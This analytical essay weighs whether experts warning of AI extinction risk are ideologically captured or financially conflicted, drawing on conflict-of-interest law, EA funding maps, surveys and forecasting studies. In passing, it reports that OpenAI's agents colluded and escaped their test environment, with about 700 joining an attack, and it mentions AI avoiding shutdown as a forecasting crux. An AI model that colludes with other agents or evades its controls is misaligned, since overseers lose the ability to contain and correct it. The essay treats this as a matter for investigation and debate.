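Most of their public proposals call for government action. The pause letter was addressed to companies, but it called for governments to step in if the companies refused. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Altman said in September 2026 that he would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements,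 and Musk and Hassabis supported independent oversight, the Free Press Journal reported.

People who ask elected legislators for a law are lobbying, however alarming their reasons. Lenin's party, by contrast, dissolved the elected assembly in 1918 after losing the election for it. Sankar is right that many of these proposals would restrict access to the most powerful AI. That is a real drawback for voters to weigh, and they could later repeal the restriction.

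His comparison fits the people who founded the companies better. According to The Economist, effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic in the belief that those who understood the dangers should control the technology's development, and plenty of them in Silicon Valley still think that only they can be trusted with it. They were not elected to that role, and The Economist adds that they have probably sped up AI by creating more laboratories and so more competition.

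The Week's *Anthropic* cites the Washington Post's finding that the company's employees think they "know what's best for the world". One former employee said many of them consider it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power" because they believe they are building AI for all humanity. Amodei often describes to them a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues more broadly that effective altruism gives very rich people moral permission to pursue wealth and power. It acknowledges that this is untrue of many adherents, some of whom fund worthwhile projects.

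This evidence concerns people who are building AI, but Sankar uses it against people who want to restrain it. A company that races towards superintelligence is also making a decision on everyone's behalf, and a law that let it continue unhindered would leave that decision with the company. Maréchal's version of the charge is more consistent here, because she directs it at the builders, including those who never mention extinction. It still would not cover an academic who asks a legislature to regulate those builders.

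### Good works and strange conclusions

Peter Singer and Adelstein answer the cult charge with effective altruism's charitable record. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) writes that donors following evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that are expected to save over 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,100 per life. Adelstein estimates that about 300,000 lives have already been saved. Both figures come from trials and models, since nobody can identify the particular children who would otherwise have died.

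The record is good evidence against the claim that the movement cares only about the apocalypse, but weaker evidence against the charge of control, because a coercive group can also run excellent hospitals. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) also disputes where the money now goes, arguing that the movement's concern increasingly extends only to other effective altruists. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism could still be right that global health gets more money than AI, if the share that stays within the movement is growing from a low base.

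Robinson blames some of the hostility on poor explanation. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he told AFP. The Economist calls the portrait of undemocratic, cultish fanatics "too crude" and praises effective altruism's charitable roots and willingness to debate anything, but it agrees with the critics that the movement's members reach some odd conclusions. Some effective altruists think insects matter more in total than people, because there are so many insects. Others would prefer trillions of people with lives barely worth living to a few billion with good ones.

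The Economist argues that the calculations involve uncertainties nobody can handle, and that people who enjoy a surprising conclusion are slow to suspect a faulty step in the argument. It too mentions Lenin, who thought that intellectuals understood the workers' interests better than the workers did, although it doubts that effective altruists are about to turn to revolutionary violence. It worries that a small group could fix on one mistaken objective and pursue it with great power, which is also what effective altruists fear an AI could do.

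This is a better criticism than the word "cult", and it identifies which arguments to distrust. Arguments for stopping AI share the weak point of the case for insects if they depend on trillions of future people, but not if they depend on what AI agents did in a test last month. Josh Marshall, who finds much of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, admits in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* that the number of doomers from that world gives him pause. He also warns readers not to conclude from the absurdity of those ideas that "AI is fine".

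## How an ideology charge differs from a financial conflict-of-interest claim

Andreessen called some AI risk experts cultists and others "paid to be doomers". These two accusations need different evidence. The first is a charge of ideological capture, which means that a shared worldview, not evidence, determines an expert's conclusions. The second is a claim of a financial conflict of interest. An expert who believed the warnings would keep making them without the salary, while one who warned only for the salary would stop, so proof of one accusation can count against the other. Yet critics often cite a grant as proof of ideology, or an old forum post as proof of a paid campaign.

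### What a conflict of interest is

Many medical writers use the US Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition of a conflict of interest, published in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under it, people have a conflict when their situation makes it more likely that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as patients' welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends.

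The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. The committee that wrote the definition called a finding of conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". It did not consider motives because outsiders can rarely infer them from many small decisions, and a thorough inquiry would invade people's privacy and take too long. It said most policies concentrate on money because money is easier to count than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, though not necessarily more corrupting.

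A critic who alleges ideological capture has to investigate motives, which the committee thought impractical. Someone who alleges a conflict of interest has less to prove. If a foundation pays a safety researcher's salary, the researcher may have a conflict even if every finding is correct, whereas a charge of capture against the same researcher is false if the findings follow from the evidence.

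| | Ideological capture charge | Financial conflict-of-interest claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic alleges | A worldview fixes the expert's conclusions | A money interest creates a risk of distorted judgment |
| Records that would support it | Failed predictions with no change of mind; the same conclusion drawn from opposite evidence | Salaries, grants, shares and their dates |
| An unpaid believer | Within reach of the charge | Out of reach |
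| A paid sceptic | Out of reach, unless the sceptic has a rival creed | Within reach of the claim |
| What would refute it | A change of mind when the evidence changed | Proof that the interest never existed or had ended before the work began |
| Usual remedy | Open debate, opposing views on the same panel, outside checks | Disclosure, selling the shares, or recusal (stepping aside from the decision) |

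Payment records can quickly settle a financial claim, but no evidence can settle the looser forms of the capture charge, because a critic can dismiss a believer's evidence as rationalisation and a believer's change of mind as public relations. Andreessen asked what would falsify the forecast of extinction, and anyone who accuses forecasters of capture should be able to say what would falsify the accusation.

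### Whether a belief can be a conflict of interest

In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a lawsuit in which the company had paid its expert witnesses well and the other side's experts had worked unpaid. He thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the subject. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with this case.

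They offer three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

1. A person can in theory get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, but can't get rid of their training or convictions.
2. A conflict pushes people in a consistent direction. Research that a company sponsors tends to favour the company.
3. A conflict can have effects far beyond one person. Tobacco money distorted the whole published literature on second-hand smoke.

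They argue that beliefs fail these tests. They think a research grant panel should recruit people with contrasting opinions and ask each to state their position in writing, but that members with a relevant financial conflict should take no part in the discussion or the decision.

The second test works less well for AI than for medicine. Bero and Grundy's example of a nonfinancial interest is the desire for fame, which can draw a scientist to either side of a debate, since climate scientists and climate change deniers have become equally well known. But a conviction that AI will probably kill everyone pushes a researcher in only one direction. The third test also fits AI less well, because a rich donor can fund hundreds of people who share a conviction, giving it the kind of reach that Bero and Grundy associate with companies.

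Their main opponents, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), argue in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts. Their most serious example is the Tuskegee study, whose researchers sacrificed the health of African-American men to satisfy their curiosity about untreated syphilis. They also argue that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, since drug companies, for example, offer favoured doctors both fees and recognition as experts. They would ask people to disclose relevant beliefs, and would respond with discussion, limits on voting or, where necessary, recusal.

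They concede that a one-line declaration of belief is hard to interpret, and ask what it would mean for someone to declare that she is a feminist. "Effective altruist" would be just as hard to interpret, since it could describe someone who buys malaria nets or someone who expects extinction by 2030. But they reply that "receives funding from Company Y" is also unclear. It could mean thousands of dollars in personal fees or a payment to the researcher's department.

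*Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (2018) is a debate between Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues and the law professor Marc Rodwin. Rodwin answered that intellectual commitments show up in a researcher's publications, where rivals can attack them, while financial interests often stay hidden. He also thought that if every source of bias counts as a conflict of interest, the term becomes another word for bias. His *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* gives examples of how long lists of supposed conflicts have become. One writer includes collegial, competitive and hierarchical relationships, which covers most of the people a researcher works with. Another counts having published a study on a question as a conflict when judging that question. By that standard, Hinton would have a conflict when judging neural networks because he has published research on them, and the ideal judge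 would be someone who had never worked on them.

Medical institutions partly share Wiersma's position. The World Association of Medical Editors counts "intellectual passion" and political or religious beliefs as possible conflicts (*Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence treats publicly expressing a clear opinion on the matter under review as a "non-pecuniary interest" (*Managing Conflicts of Interest*). Bauer et al. (2025) reviewed the literature and found general agreement that nonfinancial conflicts matter, but none on what to do about them.

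Both sides accept that beliefs can bias people, so the choice of remedy matters more than whether the bias is called a conflict of interest. Excluding people for their beliefs has a poor record. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in which every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert was excluded for supporting a drug. Wiersma and colleagues also worry about such exclusions, although they want institutions to manage beliefs. An AI panel that barred everyone who had warned of extinction and kept everyone who had ridiculed the idea would repeat the mistake.

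### Money and opinion in US law

A federal criminal statute, which Rodwin quotes from the Office of Government Ethics, bars government employees from participating personally and substantially in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also usually treats the financial interests of close relatives, friends and business associates as the employee's own. An official with shares in an AI company should therefore step aside from a decision about that company, sell the shares or obtain a waiver. The statute does not cover the official's opinion of AI, whether the official believes it will end the world or considers that fear foolish.

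The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 deals with opinions by requiring the membership of committees that advise the government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", although judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce this. Under that rule, a committee with a member who fears extinction has a reason to add someone who doesn't, but no reason to remove that member. The balance rule and the financial conflict rule can apply to the same person. An adviser who serves as a special government employee may have to sit out one discussion because of a shareholding, but can speak freely in the others.

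The legal concept also requires a duty to someone. Rodwin defines a conflict as a situation in which a person has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and an incentive or divided loyalty encourages them to breach it. A blogger who warns about AI generally has no such obligation, but an evaluator investigating a company does, and so does a congressional adviser paid by a foundation, such as the EA-funded fellows Politico reported on in 2023. Membership of a movement comes closest to a legal conflict when it brings a second role, such as a seat on the board of a campaigning group, whereas simply agreeing with the group does not create a conflict.

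### The genetic fallacy and its limit

In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Matthew Adelstein accused critics of something close to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of its source. He said that AI poses serious risks, and that some wealthy people agreeing with this "isn't an argument against it". He is right about the logic, but most people can't check the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe, so it matters how an expert came to hold an opinion. The Institute of Medicine's committee made the same point about doctors who ask to be judged on their decisions and not their finances. Many patients can't judge those decisions, and those who can may find out too late.

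A warning from a captured expert is weak evidence if the expert would be almost as likely to give it when the risk isn't serious. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent probability that the risk from AI is serious, and a captured expert would warn with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.90 if it isn't. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the risk is serious in 100, and the expert warns in 95 of them. The expert also warns in 810 of the other 900. The risk is therefore serious in 95 of the 905 cases with a warning, so hearing one raises the reader's probability only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

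An independent expert would warn with probability 0.60 if the risk is serious and 0.20 if it isn't. If the risk is serious in 100 of 1,000 cases, the expert would give 60 warnings in those cases and 180 in the other 900, so the risk would be serious in 60 of the 240 cases with a warning, or 25 percent.

| Expert | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Reader's probability after a warning | Reader's probability after no warning |
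|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | 5.3% |

If a reader trusts a warning and then learns that the expert was captured, the probability of danger should fall from 25 percent to about 10.5 percent, but not below the original 10 percent. Capture removes the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. To justify a figure below 10 percent, a critic would have to show that the expert is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, or offer separate evidence about the technology.

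Less intuitively, the last column shows that with these numbers, a captured expert who declines to warn lowers the probability as much as an independent one does, because silence from someone who nearly always warns is surprising. The same calculation applies to paid sceptics. Suppose a company lobbyist would dismiss the risk with probability 0.95 if it isn't serious and 0.90 if it is. The lobbyist's reassurance then lowers the reader's probability only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

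All these figures are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones. To estimate them for a particular expert, a critic would have to know what the expert would have said if the evidence had been different. The calculation covers only warnings that rest on the expert's word. When an expert publishes an experiment that others can repeat, readers can rely on the repetition instead, though the expert's beliefs may still have influenced which experiments got done. A second expert who agreed would raise the probability from 25 to 50 percent, but only if neither had taken the opinion from the other.

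### Weiss-Blatt's map of donors and groups

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has spent years mapping the organisations concerned that AI could cause human extinction. According to Roytburg, she documents hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium, and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She names Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as by far the largest funder, and concludes that the movement is "top down". David Sacks has cited her research as evidence that donors manufactured public distrust of AI.

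Her total is over $1 billion. She explained it in a post on X, which is preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and including it gives roughly $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion. The addition is about right, but nearly all of the $665 million came from one gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021. That gift makes up around half of either total, and the institute has not necessarily spent the money on spreading a message.

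These links are financial, so anyone can check most of them in grant databases and tax filings. They support a claim of financial conflict, since an organisation that depends on one foundation has a reason not to publish what the foundation would dislike. The conflict differs from a tobacco company's sponsorship of research because a foundation may have no product to sell. Its influence, if it has any, comes from its donors' convictions. Nor can readers tell from the grants whether the money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already agreed.

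Nobody seriously disputes that the network exists. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff, calls it a "philanthropic ecosystem", and Weiss-Blatt also uses the word "ecosystem". The dispute is over whether it works "top down", and showing that it does would require evidence that donors give instructions. Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which is a poor match for the message Sacks thinks the donors paid to spread.

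Weiss-Blatt has also collected evidence about belief. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes old forum posts to argue that the movement's founders planned from the start to use global poverty to recruit people and then move them on to AI. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can recommended that a related careers project talk publicly about "lives saved" and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander thought in 2015 that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

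These posts are good evidence that some influential people put existential risk first and advised others to play it down. Recruits who felt misled have a fair complaint. But a 2019 guide from the movement, which Weiss-Blatt also quotes, told members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. And hiding a belief from recruits doesn't show that evidence could not have changed that belief.

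The dates also weaken the claim that donors bought the belief. Weiss-Blatt reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on her map, made AI safety a priority in 2016. The most striking posts date from 2011 to 2015, so their writers were already worried about existential risk by then. This timing fits the charge of ideology better than the charge that people were "paid to be doomers".

### The Stanford Review's investigation

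In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Its account starts on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put forward AI bills. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for government help in slowing automated AI development. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the attack on 26 August. Coxon then resigned, and Amodei published his essay on 12 September.

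The Review infers coordination from the connections between the people involved. The table sorts the main connections by what they could show if accurate.

| Link that The Stanford Review reports | Kind of link | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's largest donors | Money | A financial conflict |
| Anthropic ranks first and second among contributors to Obernolte and Lieu | Money | A company's interest in two legislators |
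| Steven Adler, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, which supported the letter, gave to a political committee financed largely with Anthropic's money | Money leaving Adler's pocket | His political views |
| METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015 | Belief | Her views at that time |
| Several researchers have accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum | Belief, weakly | An interest in the discussion |
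| Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on the investigation, previously worked at two EA research groups | Past employment | His probable views and former income |
| Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organisation, shared a home with Amodei in the 2010s | Acquaintance | That they know each other |
| A founder of Redwood once dated a former FTX executive | Acquaintance | Nothing about the investigation |

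Dates and other records undermine some of the links. The Review connects Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, to Bankman-Fried through Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from his FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. The article also describes Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark. It states that over 1,200 agents colluded to escape their test environment, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

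One of the closest personal ties is that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, is married to Christiano. The law could treat a spouse's financial stake as her own, so it would be reasonable to ask whether Christiano had a stake in the outcome. The Review doesn't identify one.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, confirms that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood and reports a grant of $36 million. But Stan also reports that OpenAI brought Redwood in, so a network scheming against OpenAI would have needed the company's help to get its investigators inside.

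The financial conflict may also be more complicated than the Review suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. If Moskovitz still has an interest in Anthropic, his foundation's grantees might have a reason to criticize OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. Stan describes how charities hoping for some of the new AI wealth might not want to frighten investors in either company. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects that wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share sales. These claims are about incentives that would apply even to people with no ideology.

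Coxon's resignation is the strongest evidence of planning. According to the Review, the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which had supported the employees' letter. Coxon probably arranged the publicity beforehand and may have told some allies, though they could also have read the interview and looked for him. Axios reports that he had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, so he already had contacts in the field. Preparing a media launch is ordinary for someone making a public accusation. It doesn't show that anyone had planned the bills in July or the investigation in August, and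 the Review offers no message or draft connecting them.

The remaining links have the same weakness as the captured expert's warning. A few foundations fund much of AI safety and many people in the field know each other, so a reporter looking for ties between two safety organisations will probably find some whether or not they are conspiring. A draft of Lieu's bill from before the attack, or an instruction from a funder to METR, would be much stronger evidence because neither would be likely to exist without a plan. The Review grants that the campaign's recommendations might reduce existential risk, then suggests that safety may be a distraction from the network's "ultimate motives", but never says what those motives are.

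The Review's own connections show how little this method proves. Peter Thiel co-founded the paper in 1987, and David Sacks once edited it. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, where Shyam Sankar was working when he published his attack on effective altruism a few weeks before the Review's article. None of this shows that any of the three men was involved in the investigation.

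## Whether expert views on AI risk follow evidence or group membership

Maps of donors, friendships and former jobs show who knows whom, but not why anyone believes what they do. The charge of ideological capture also has three implications that are easier to check. If a worldview determines the experts' conclusions, few people outside the movements would share their fear, their estimates would stay the same whatever happens in AI research, and their forecasts would do badly, because a belief that ignores evidence can come true only by luck.

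### How far the worry has spread

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley with roots in the rationalist community, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people based on where they have published, so it reaches the whole field, not only those already worried about AI risk. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 (10 percent) replied, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026.

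The best-known question, as quoted from the 2023 survey in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. AI Impacts used three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of them, 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

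The table compares this survey with the previous one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the previous survey. The number of authors contacted in 2023 comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers whose addresses AI Impacts had | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
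| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% to an outcome that bad | 38% to 51%, depending on wording | 51%, all versions combined |

These answers cover both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones. In 2024, 34 percent favoured faster progress over the next five years, 34 percent favoured slower progress and 29 percent favoured the current pace.

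As Portfolio points out, these figures are compatible with RAI UK's survey, in which 3 percent named extinction as their greatest worry, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey too, 83 percent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

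Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for leaning towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misconceptions, which she partly blamed on her own terse account of the 2022 survey. She and her colleagues had checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences between groups, but it does not show what the people who did not reply think about extinction.

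In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40 percent of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad would represent only about 20 percent of the field. The same correction would reduce the 51 percent in the latest survey to about 26 percent. Even if everyone who didn't answer thought the risk was below 10 percent, roughly 760 published AI researchers would still have put it at 10 percent or more. Some of them probably read LessWrong, but the fear is far from limited to the movements' members.

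Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent online poll of 103 AI researchers, which Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, because it was small, conducted online, and followed a month of frightening headlines.

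The surveys therefore count against the simplest form of the capture charge, but they don't show why the worry spread. By October 2023 most AI researchers had probably heard about both open letters, and a movement could have persuaded people outside it even if its message was mistaken.

### What the worried experts have read

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out what separates worried experts from the rest. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

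| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

All three groups agreed on average that researchers should be concerned, which fits the larger surveys. But the safety researchers held much stronger opinions than everyone else, and they firmly rejected the idea that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Belonging to the AI safety field is associated with particular beliefs, but a sample of ten people, mostly from one fellowship, can't show whether the field produces those beliefs or attracts people who already have them.

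Field also asked about ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (In the abstract, Field states that only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) A third knew equally little about the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people want. Only 2 percent were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

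The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that AI safety needs to be explained better. A critic could reply that knowing a doctrine well isn't evidence that it's true, since the people who know the most theology are often the most devout. The critic could add that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, which Field attributes to their interest in future systems.

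A survey taken at one time can't show whether experts read about AI risk before or after they began to worry about it. But Field's survey does weaken the argument, often made by sceptics, that most AI experts have considered the case for extinction risk and rejected it. Many of the respondents had never come across the central argument about goals and resources.

### Whether anyone changes their mind

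AI Impacts has repeatedly asked experts when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a threshold it calls high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, the combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found no significant change, and the 2022 survey's date was 2060. After ChatGPT was released, the date moved to 2047 by October 2023 and to 2042 by December 2024.

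Researchers barely changed their forecast for six years, then brought it forward by 13 years in the following year, when AI models improved dramatically in public. People who follow evidence or fashion would both behave like that, but the timing is hard to explain if a fixed ideology determined the answers. A change in who took part probably doesn't explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew on four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from those venues had opinions similar to the others'.

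The dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2024 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the answer was 2098. In 2023, people asked for the year when the probability would reach a given level put the 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The change between surveys means more than any particular year, because AI Impacts kept most questions the same.

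Most of these researchers are not the people whom critics accuse of capture, though. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested more committed people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024. Half of the 22 participants were AI experts worried about extinction, and the rest were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events. For eight weeks they discussed each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

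The worried participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Both shifts were small, and the worried side's was larger in both percentage points and odds. The most useful event the participants found for resolving the disagreement was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether that had happened by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

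If failing to change one's mind is a sign of capture, the sceptics showed it at least as much as the worried participants. A better explanation is that the two sides began with different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics tended to expect change to remain as gradual as it usually has been, and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The worried participants thought that machines more capable than people would break the usual pattern. Eight weeks of discussion could not show which side was right. The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30 percent and the worried participants put it at 40 percent.

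In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On extinction, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Critics who use the TESCREAL acronym might instead expect the underlying disagreement to be about values, such as how much future people matter. Values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions.

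Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the risk of extinction from AI is effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99 percent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Longtermist ethics is therefore unlikely to be what divides them, at least in the arguments they give in public. Koçak and colleagues caution that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones.

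The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of experts and superforecasters, and it compares their predictions with what happens. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The article's own view is that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still disturbingly high. The panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. Scoring predictions over several years should gradually show whose assumptions work better, which eight weeks of discussion could not do.

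Some experts have publicly changed their minds. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A critic could object that his colleagues would have welcomed this change. Bengio's growing optimism in January 2026 is better evidence against ideological capture, because he had become known for his warnings and his own research led him to soften them.

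### Forecasts that did well and forecasts that missed

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but people have been forecasting the arrival of advanced AI long enough to compare some of their answers. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people. They report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) that respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and about a one in three chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

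The sample was easy to criticize. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that only 29 were leading AI experts by citation count. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it is coming soon. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that a broader group did give a later date in 2016, when 352 of the 1,634 authors AI Impacts contacted replied.

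By the end of 2024, however, the broader field's date of 2042 fell within the range that the AGI enthusiasts had helped to produce twelve years earlier, even though the field had applied a stricter test. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, whereas AI Impacts asks about every task. Mainstream opinion moved towards the enthusiasts rather than the reverse, though this doesn't prove them right, since 2042 is still a long way off.

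Forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities have been both too early and too late. Researchers underestimated progress in mathematics, for example. In 2023 they expected AI to take longer to produce publishable mathematical theorems than to do nearly any other task on a list of 39. Three years later, people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

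People who expected rapid progress have been wrong too, especially about work in the physical world. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for AI researchers. They gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. Since the pause letter of 2023, companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, although the letter did not predict one by any particular date.

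Since 2016, scenarios in which AI systems take over AI research have become more plausible, but events have given much less support to scenarios that require machines to run mines, power stations and factories without people. This difference matters for the extinction argument because a system that killed everyone while it still depended on their work would soon stop running. Anyone predicting extinction therefore has to explain how the system could keep running without human workers.

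### The attack on Hugging Face

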